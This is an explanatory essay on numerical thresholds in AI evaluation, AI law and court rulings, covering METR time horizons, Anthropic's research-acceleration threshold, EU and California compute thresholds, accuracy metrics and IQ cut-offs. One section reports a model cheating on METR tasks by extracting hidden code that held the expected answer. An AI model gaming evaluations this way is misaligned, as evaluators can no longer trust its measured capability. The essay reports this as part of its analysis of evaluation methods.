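The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that month that police chiefs had raised the setting in 2024 after learning of the bias, then reversed the change when forces complained of losing leads. The higher setting had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent, a loss of 420 leads per 1,000 searches. The figure doesn't show how many of those leads would have been correct, which a force needs to know to weigh the lost leads against the false matches avoided. The police pointed out that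 officers check each possible match. The Home Office has since bought different software.

### How often must a model succeed?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how it measures the length of tasks a model can complete. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80 percent chance.

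The figures below show how much the required success rate matters. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took them from METR's data file in October 2026. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. METR had not then published horizons for most newer models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
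| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |

Opus 4.6 can handle tasks that take more than a full working day at the 50 percent threshold, but little more than an hour at the 80 percent threshold. Raising the threshold also moves it from well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro to behind it.

The fitted curve shows where the order reverses. If h is the 50 percent horizon and k is a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of completing a task of length t is

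P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ).

The two horizons in the table give a k of about 0.6 for Opus 4.6 and 0.95 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The curves cross at tasks of about 2.3 hours, which both models complete about 73 percent of the time. Opus therefore ranks higher if the required success rate is below that, and Gemini if it is above. But the confidence intervals overlap for both horizons, so the reversal may be due to chance.

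The right success rate depends on the purpose. A programmer who can quickly check the work may accept 50 percent, while a company that lets a model run unsupervised may need far more than 80 percent. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99 percent would give a horizon of about 20 seconds, but that estimate is unreliable because it applies the formula so far from the data.

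### Combining repeated trials

METR runs each task six times. Suppose a model has an independent 50 percent chance of success on every run. Its average success rate would be 50 percent, but it would succeed at least once on 98 percent of tasks and all six times on only 2 percent.

Real runs are less independent than that. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on each mixed task was 50 percent, it would succeed at least once on about 66 percent of all the tasks and every time on about 34 percent. The average is again 50 percent, but the other two figures are much closer together. Readers can't tell from the average alone whether more attempts would help.

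The "at least once" figure is relevant to an attacker who needs one working exploit and can discard the failures, while a bank that wants a model to process payments needs the "every time" figure.

### Runs in which the model cheated

An evaluator may also have to decide whether to count some runs. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

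METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a 50 percent horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating raised it to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270. The confidence interval for the first figure was 5 to 40 hours, which excludes both of the others. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmarks and the general trend in AI to conclude that Sol had not reached OpenAI's highest threshold for AI that improves itself.

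### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, since faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behavior. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution, rather than more computing power or another input, explains the increase.

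In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which Anthropic shared with METR, put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2.

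METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR (2026) had also criticized the company's previous report, from February, finding that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small.

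METR's wording was better for readers, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent and the uncertainty was far larger. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Brinsa reports that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

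The published evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. METR's main analysis found that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. The choice of models also mattered, since adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

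The policy and METR's analysis also use different baselines. The policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, while METR used the pace over a particular period. If the fastest sustained pace was 20 percent above METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. If AI was already helping during METR's baseline period, the pace without AI was slower than that baseline and the acceleration is larger.

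Whether the threshold is met also depends on how much of the increase AI must cause. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October. If the pace of progress doubled, AI alone would then have raised it by a factor of about 1.8. That meets the threshold if AI only has to be the main cause of a doubling, but not if AI has to cause the whole doubling.

### Whose speed counts?

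In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but the estimate is compatible with a doubling of overall progress because researchers' work is only one of the inputs.

Cotra explains the difference by separating two sources of model progress, more training computation and better software. Only software progress speeds up when researchers work faster. If software normally provides half of all progress, it has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If it provides two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

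Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power keeps growing as before, the speedup in researchers' work must be the square of the speedup in software. Cotra puts the software speedup at 2 to 3, which means that researchers' work must go 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises her estimate to about 10 because improvements get harder to find. Under these simple assumptions, "twice as fast" and "ten times as fast" could both describe the same company. A policy that set its threshold at 2 would be close to meaningless unless it specified which speed the threshold applied to.

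### Expected progress

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus for selling shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a November 10 amendment, it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, concluded that this model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the report concerns a single model, while the amendment concerns where the research is heading.

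The policy allows this because it covers progress that the company either observes or expects. Suppose the measured acceleration is 1.8 and rises by 0.1 a month. If the threshold is 2, observed progress will reach it in two months, but expected progress already meets it. The earlier warning is useful when a danger grows quickly, because confirming a change of pace may take several months of data. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they see the evidence for it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

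In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed basing a common threshold on the observed rate of AI progress. Their procedure is to choose a measure of progress, determine its normal trend, and test whether a new model breaks that trend. Companies and auditors could apply the same test without having to agree on a particular harm that faster research would cause.

A break in a trend shows that something changed, but not that AI caused it. A new source of computing power could have the same effect. The test also depends on how noisy the measure is. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year, and models typically land within 2 points of the trend. If the pace doubles, a model released three months later will be only 2.5 points above the trend, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, but after a year the gap will be 10 points.

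As with uplift, a baseline that evaluators keep updating can hide a gradual change. The test also needs data from inside the companies. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule that out.

### Reporting every plausible cut-off

A threshold sweep reports the result at each plausible cut-off instead of at just one. For face recognition, it would show how many genuine matches the software finds at each setting and how many false ones it reports. If one system is better throughout the plausible range, the choice of cut-off doesn't affect which to buy. If the ranking changes within that range, as in the example of the two chatbots, readers can see at which cut-off it changes.

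But a police officer still has to pick a setting, and a sweep can't determine how many missed suspects are as bad as one wrongful stop. Each side in a dispute can also quote whichever figure from the sweep favors it. And a sweep can't fix a poor proxy. A word-matching score will miss a copied plot at every cut-off.

### Confidence intervals at the cut-off

A confidence interval shows whether a result is clearly on one side of a threshold. If a policy required action at a 50 percent horizon of eight hours, Opus 4.6's estimate of 12.0 hours would exceed the threshold, but its interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours also includes values below it. As in the laboratory trial of uplift, the decision would depend on how much caution the policy required.

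Intervals matter just as much when a test finds no errors. If n independent trials produce no errors, a 95 percent interval for the error rate extends up to about 3/n. Amazon's test found no false matches for 535 members of Congress, so the true rate could have been as high as 0.56 percent, or 56 false matches in 10,000 similar searches.

An ordinary interval covers only the uncertainty included in its calculation. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for Anthropic's acceleration reflected uncertainty in each model's score, but not uncertainty from the choice of models. The intervals for long tasks have another problem, because only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. More runs of the same five tasks would narrow the interval without showing how a model does on other long tasks.

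### Fixing the threshold before seeing the data

An evaluator who can choose the threshold after seeing the results can usually find one that gives the desired result. If an evaluator tries five independent analyses, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Different thresholds on the same data are not independent, so the chance is lower, but still above 5 percent. Publishing the threshold and the method in advance removes this freedom.

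Results can be compared over time only if the threshold stays fixed. Anthropic lists three revisions of its policy that took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the threshold for automated research among the parts that had changed since the previous report. When a threshold needs correcting, an evaluator can report the result under both the old and new versions, so that readers can tell a change in the model from a change in the threshold.

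Fixing one number in advance leaves other choices open. Anthropic had set its factor of 2 before the August report, but the estimate still depended on the baseline, the index and the models included. METR had a standard rule for cheating before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Under that rule, the estimate was 11.3 hours, but METR didn't trust it because the model had cheated on so many of the tasks.

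## Which numbers have legislators written into AI law?

Legislators have put few numbers into AI law so far. The main ones are thresholds for how much computation went into training a model, or for how many people and how much property it could harm. Only lawmakers or regulators can change these numbers, whereas a company can revise its own threshold whenever it likes. The European Union described the accuracy it requires of high-risk systems in words and left others to set the numbers.

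| Number | Source | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations | EU guidelines | Indicates that a model able to generate language, images or video is "general-purpose" |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act | Creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
| One-third of the original model's compute | EU guidelines | Indicates that a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties |
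| 10²⁶ operations | California's SB 53 | Defines a "frontier model" |
| More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Defines a "catastrophic risk" |

### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that it takes to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate it. The first works from the model's design. For a standard language model, the usual approximation is

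C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 percent of that speed, they complete 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

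Both laws count computation beyond the main training run. The AI Act's preamble includes later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, and SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

The European Commission set its lowest training-compute threshold at 10²³ floating-point operations, based on what models with about a billion parameters typically take to train. That value depends heavily on which models the Commission used as examples. It had proposed a different value in its public consultation, then dropped several smaller models from its examples because academics and nonprofits had trained them only for research. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and a model above the threshold can still fall outside the rules if it does only one thing, such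 as transcribing speech.

### A presumption in Europe, a definition in California

The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. A model falls into this category if it has capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

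A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so a notification can be due before the model exists. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the main training run starts, because companies reserve chips long before they use them.

The provider can try to rebut the presumption in the same notification. The burden is on the provider to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones, using benchmark results or, if training isn't finished, forecasts of them. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds 10²⁵. Safeguards don't count as a rebuttal, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still has the risks they are meant to reduce. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end, but the provider must notify it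 again if the facts change substantially.

The standard set by "the most advanced models" rises as the technology improves. A model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations might have been among the best in 2024 and far behind in 2026, so a presumption based on a fixed number should become easier to rebut each year.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users, scalability or access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The provider can ask for a reassessment six months later.

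California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has no rebuttal or designation procedure. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how capable the model is. This threshold works like the state's 0.08% blood-alcohol limit for drivers, which defines the offense, while the EU's works like the presumption that a driver was under the influence. Unlike drunk driving, crossing either compute threshold is legal, but it brings duties. SB 53's heavier duties, which include publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

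The two numbers also differ in how easily they can be changed. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text as of July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, but it requires the Commission to amend that figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithms improve. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states block it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

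### Modified models

The AI Act doesn't specify when a company that further trains an existing model becomes responsible for the result. The Commission proposed that the company become the provider of the modified model if its own training took more than one-third of the compute used for the original. If the original posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too.

The Commission chose a ratio because training on the same amount of extra data takes more operations for a large model than for a small one, so a large model would have reached a fixed threshold with less data. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach one-third.

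Oddly, a company can become a provider after a smaller modification if the original developer keeps its compute secret, as most do. Suppose the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that knows this figure becomes a provider when its modification uses one-third of it, or 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that can't find out or estimate the figure has to use one-third of the legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is one-sixth as much.

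The one-third ratio is also a poor proxy for danger. A small amount of further training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, which changes the risk substantially while adding few operations. The Commission treats the ratio as indicative and looks for a significant change in generality, capabilities or risk, so it has some room to respond to such cases.

### Capable models below 10²⁶

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published some of the company's training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The post is mainly about other ways to measure progress, but it also bears directly on California's SB 53. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026),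 so they are not "frontier models" under the law.

The LessWrong discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving out part of the training. It also notes that the figure covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest may have used more. If they did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, though its duties would not extend to the smaller models.

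IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute can miss capable models if used alone, and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently. This makes the recommendation more credible than one that would burden only competitors.

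### How quickly does a compute threshold age?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take

C / gᵗ

operations after t years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a common scale and estimated an improvement of about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months, roughly the time since California enacted SB 53. What took 10²⁶ operations then would take about 10²⁵ now, which is the threshold that Anthropic recommends.

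The EU's number is older, dating from the Act's adoption in mid-2024. Over the two and a half years since, sixfold annual gains compound to a factor of about 88. A capability that took 10²⁵ operations then would now take about 1.1 × 10²³, close to the Commission's threshold for calling a model general-purpose at all.

Other evidence suggests much slower gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes more than three and a half years, and the EU's 10²⁵ would have shrunk only to about 2 × 10²⁴.

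Neither rate necessarily applies to all models. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the EU threshold, and covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Small experiments may therefore understate gains at the frontier, and a rate measured at the frontier may overstate how quickly models trained with little compute can catch up. But even the slower rate would make a fixed threshold badly out of date within a few years.

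A model's capabilities also depend on computation done after training, which these laws don't count. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws largely assume models become more capable through more pretraining, while companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more computation each time it answers.

### Should the threshold go up or down?

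Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but growth in the number of large models is a reason to raise it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

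Both arguments can be right because they depend on different aims for the law. The threshold has to fall as the ability to help someone build a weapon takes less compute, if the law is meant to cover every model with that ability, but it has to rise as the leading models use more compute, if the law is meant to cover only those. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which favors raising its threshold of 10²⁵. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, which favors lowering its threshold of 10²⁶. A threshold defined as a share of the largest training run would adjust automatically, but it would suit only a law aimed at the leading models, and developers would need to know their competitors' secret compute figures.

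The legal scholar Jonas Schuett argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) that a good legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical progress. A definition based on compute is precise, and developers can easily calculate the figure, but it adapts poorly to technical progress, so over time it covers both too much and too little.

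### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper published when the EU was adopting its AI law, defends compute thresholds as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Supporters of these thresholds don't claim that the number measures danger. The paper argues that a model that crosses the threshold should undergo evaluations and risk assessments, and that the results should determine which safeguards it needs. It also argues that regulators should update the number and add other metrics as the technology changes.

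The case for a compute filter rests largely on timing and effort. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, while a test of dangerous capabilities needs a model to test. Calculating compute also takes little work compared with an uplift trial that lasts months. The filter spares thousands of developers of small models from proving that their models are harmless.

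Compute is also easier to check than most claims about a model. An inspector can compare an estimate based on the model's design with one based on the chips and the electricity they used. A developer also can't lower the figure by training the model to underperform. But the inspector needs access to the company's records. Anthropic says outsiders generally overestimated its compute, so they could not have worked out which Claude models SB 53 covered.

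Alternatives to compute also have weaknesses. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, to help set common limits. Kaplan objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with evidence about how well they evade monitoring and how much of the research AI is doing. That would measure danger more directly, but most of the evidence would arrive later than a compute estimate.

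Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ is easier to defend as a filter than California's 10²⁶. A European provider whose model is wrongly flagged has some paperwork to do and can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. California cannot cover a capable model below 10²⁶ without changing the law, so it needs a lower threshold or another way to cover such models.

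### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also set numerical thresholds for harm. According to Anterola and colleagues' summary, both laws define a catastrophic risk as one of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's legislature first set the threshold at 100 people, and the state later adopted California's figure of 50.

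California narrows its definition with conditions beyond these numbers. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

The single-incident rule makes the legal test different from the expected-harm calculations that researchers use. Suppose a model enables 1,000 cyberattacks a year that each do $2 million of damage. The total is $2 billion, but no single attack comes near the legal threshold. Another model creates a 1 percent chance each year of one attack that does $1.5 billion of damage. Its expected damage is only $15 million a year, but it may pose a catastrophic risk under the law. Anterola and colleagues note a related mismatch. The $500 billion estimate of global cyber damage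 that they took from other researchers is an annual total and includes spending on defense.

The numbers define how bad an outcome must be, but not how likely. Suppose 20 groups a year try to carry out an attack that would kill more than 50 people, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 2 percent. If a new model doubles each group's chance, the chance of at least one success rises to about 4 percent. Deciding whether two extra percentage points are a "material" risk takes judgment, and the 50-death threshold doesn't help.

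A developer also cannot show from experience before release that the annual risk is below one in 1,000. If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate could still be up to about 3/n, so the developer would need about 3,000 comparable models, each in use for a year without such an incident. Developers replace their models within months. They therefore have to estimate the risk from indirect evidence, which Anterola and colleagues found too limited for biological weapons.

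"Materially contribute" also requires a baseline. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's help because a competitor's model gives the same help. It can cite a textbook, but someone has to judge whether the textbook's information is similar enough.

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk, including the capability thresholds they use, but in practice they do not have to prove before release that a model would stay below the 50-death threshold. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to follow the published framework. The statutory number sets the scale of disaster that companies must plan for, while the companies set their own thresholds for what counts as "meaningful" or "significant"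 help from a model. After a disaster, investigators could count the injured and the damage, but they would still have to show what the model contributed.

### Four choices behind "appropriate" accuracy

For high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring or medical diagnosis, Article 15 of the AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. In its request for technical standards, the Commission defined accuracy broadly, as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, not as the percentage of correct answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices involved in judging whether a system meets this requirement.

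The first is which metrics to use, and the second is how to trade them off. The table compares the melanoma detector described earlier (A) with an invented detector (B) that flags people less readily. Both examine 10,000 people, 20 of whom have melanoma. A finds 18 of the cancers and wrongly flags 399 healthy people, while B finds 14 and wrongly flags 86.

| Metric | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
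| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 96.0% | 99.1% |
| Recall | Share of cancers found | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | Share of flagged people who have cancer | 4.3% | 14% |
| F1 score | A combination of precision and recall | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the shares of sick and healthy people classified correctly | 93.0% | 84.6% |

B does better than A on accuracy, precision and the F1 score, but worse on the other two metrics. A finds four more cancers than B but raises 313 more false alarms, so A is the better choice if missing a cancer is more than about 78 times as bad as a false alarm. None of the metrics shows that ratio. Raising the F score's adjustable setting, β, gives recall more weight, but A overtakes B only when β exceeds about 7.1. A doctor reading the documentation would struggle to work out what that setting implies about patients. Uberti-Bona Marin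 and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the metrics separately and explaining the value judgment behind any combination.

The third choice is the test data. Developers often divide their data so that the training and test sets have the same proportions of, for example, men and women. Doing this for sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis at once takes a very large collection, and balancing each trait separately can leave some combinations almost untested. If a test set of 1,000 melanomas includes 20 from black women, a detector could find 90 percent overall but only 10 of those 20. That result is compatible with a true rate of about 27 to 73 percent for black women. If photographs of the same patient are in both the training and test sets, the score may also not show how well the detector works on new patients.

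The last choice is the acceptance threshold. A provider that compares its system with doctors has to decide whether the system must beat them on every metric or only some, and whether it must pass separately for each group of patients. The provider also has to decide how much of the confidence interval may lie below the threshold. If the system performs a task nobody did before, there may be no existing performance to compare it with.

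### Who makes the choices now

For now, providers make all four choices. Most are allowed to assess their own compliance, although a melanoma detector would probably need approval from an outside body because it is a medical device. Providers must document and justify their metrics, and state the expected accuracy both overall and for the groups on which the system will be used. They must disclose figures for groups but don't have to reach a set level, as under New York City's law on hiring tools. National authorities can review the choices once a system is on sale, and the organizations that use it must monitor how it performs.

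European standards bodies are writing a technical standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, which was still a draft when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues checked in January 2026. Following it will be voluntary, and will bring a presumption of compliance only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. The same bodies are preparing two task-specific reports, one on computer vision and one on language. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that either report will settle which errors are acceptable, because standards bodies usually avoid such questions and experts disagree on the answers.

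The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish whether anyone was developing them. Without a benchmark or a finished standard, the company that makes detector B could document its F1 score, explain that false alarms burden hospitals, and declare 70 percent recall appropriate. An authority that disagreed would have no official number to cite and would have to argue about how bad a missed cancer is.

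## When do courts accept a numerical cut-off, and when do they refuse one?

American courts have ruled on numerical cut-offs for intelligence, accounting errors and cancer risk, among other things. They usually accept a number as evidence, and sometimes as a presumption, but they are more reluctant to let it decide a case by itself. Some important decisions are exceptions.

### An IQ score of 71

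In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disabilities, and it left the states to decide how to identify them. Doctors look for significantly below-average intellectual functioning, difficulty coping with everyday life ("deficits in adaptive functioning"), and the appearance of both before adulthood. Florida's courts required a prisoner to show an IQ score of 70 or below before presenting any other evidence.

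In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), five of the nine Supreme Court justices found this rule unconstitutional. Freddie Lee Hall, on death row for a 1978 murder, had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years, scoring from 60 to 80. The sentencing court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, which left 71 as the lowest.

An IQ of 70 is two standard deviations below the average of 100, but a person's score can change from one test to the next with health, practice, the examiner's manner or lucky guesses. According to the Court, a score of 71 generally indicates a range of 66 to 76 with 95 percent confidence, which implies a standard error of 2.5 points. A person who would average 68 over many tests would therefore score 71 or higher about 16 percent of the time.

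Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, faulted Florida's rule for treating the score as conclusive when experts would consider other evidence, and for ignoring the imprecision that the tests' designers acknowledge. "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number," he wrote. If a score falls within the test's margin of error, the state must let the prisoner present other evidence, including evidence about everyday functioning.

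Hall had not challenged the rules in states that used a cut-off of 75 or higher, and the Court left those rules alone. On a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of people score 70 or below and 4.8 percent score 75 or below, so raising the cut-off from 70 to 75 roughly doubles the share of people who can present other evidence.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, pointed out that Florida already allowed several tests. If the errors on separate tests were independent, a person with a true average of 68 who took two tests would score 71 or higher on both only about 2.5 percent of the time. But the majority had noted that a flawed test, or one consistently given in the same flawed way, can produce the same wrong score repeatedly.

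The two sides also counted different states when deciding whether American society had rejected Florida's rule. The majority counted 41 of the 50 states in which a score of 71 would not automatically make a prisoner eligible for execution, including 19 that had abolished or suspended the death penalty. Alito excluded those 19. By his count, 12 of the remaining 31 took measurement error into account, 10 did not require it, and 9 had taken no clear position. He also objected to relying on professional associations, whose definitions change. One had raised its cut-off from 70 to about 75 in 1992 and lowered it again in 2002.

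### Five scores for one prisoner

The Court applied *Hall* in *Moore v. Texas* (2017). Bobby Moore had an IQ score of 74, which the test's margin of error turned into a range of 69 to 79. The Texas court had dismissed the lower part of that range because he had probably been depressed and making little effort during the test. The Supreme Court held that such facts about a person cannot narrow the margin of error. The Texas court ruled against Moore again, and in 2019 the Supreme Court concluded that he had an intellectual disability.

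The Court has still not resolved how states may consider several scores together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026). It had agreed to answer that question in an Alabama case but dismissed the case in May 2026 without deciding the merits.

Joseph Smith, the prisoner in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on IQ tests. All are above 70, but the 72 had a standard error of 3 points, so his true score could have been 69. A federal judge called it a close case, considered evidence of how Smith functioned in everyday life, and found that he had an intellectual disability. An appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case, which left that ruling in place.

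Justice Sonia Sotomayor supported the dismissal because all the parties agreed that the Constitution prescribes no single formula. No testifying expert had combined Smith's scores mathematically. Alito thought that the Court should have given guidance and that *Hall* still allows a cut-off of 70 if courts account for measurement error. He suggested that courts could combine several scores into a composite, take the median, or accept an expert's judgment about where the scores cluster.

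Alito was right that the lower end of the lowest score's error range is a poor estimate of a person's IQ. He imagined a prisoner with one score of 71 and eleven others, ten of them in the 90s or at 100. The 71 would almost certainly be a fluke. But a composite of his scores would not have settled Smith's case.

When all of a person's scores are low, a composite is lower than their average, because doing badly on five tests is rarer than doing badly on one. Smith's scores are 25, 26, 28, 22 and 26 points below 100, a total of 127. If ρ is the average correlation between the tests, a standard formula gives

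composite = 100 − 127 / √(5 + 20ρ).

Suppose each test has a standard error of 3 points. With a correlation of 0.9, the composite is about 73.5, with a 95 percent range of 70.7 to 76.3. With 0.8, it is about 72.3, with a range of 69.4 to 75.2. Alito would let a court reject a claim if the range stays above 70, so Smith could lose on his scores alone, and be executed, if the correlation is 0.9 but not if it is 0.8. No expert had presented this correlation to the trial court.

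Experts also disagree about which scores to trust. Alito cited research suggesting that higher scores are more accurate, because anxiety, tiredness and lack of effort lower a score. Sotomayor cited a professional association's argument that when all the scores are far below average, the true score may be lower still.

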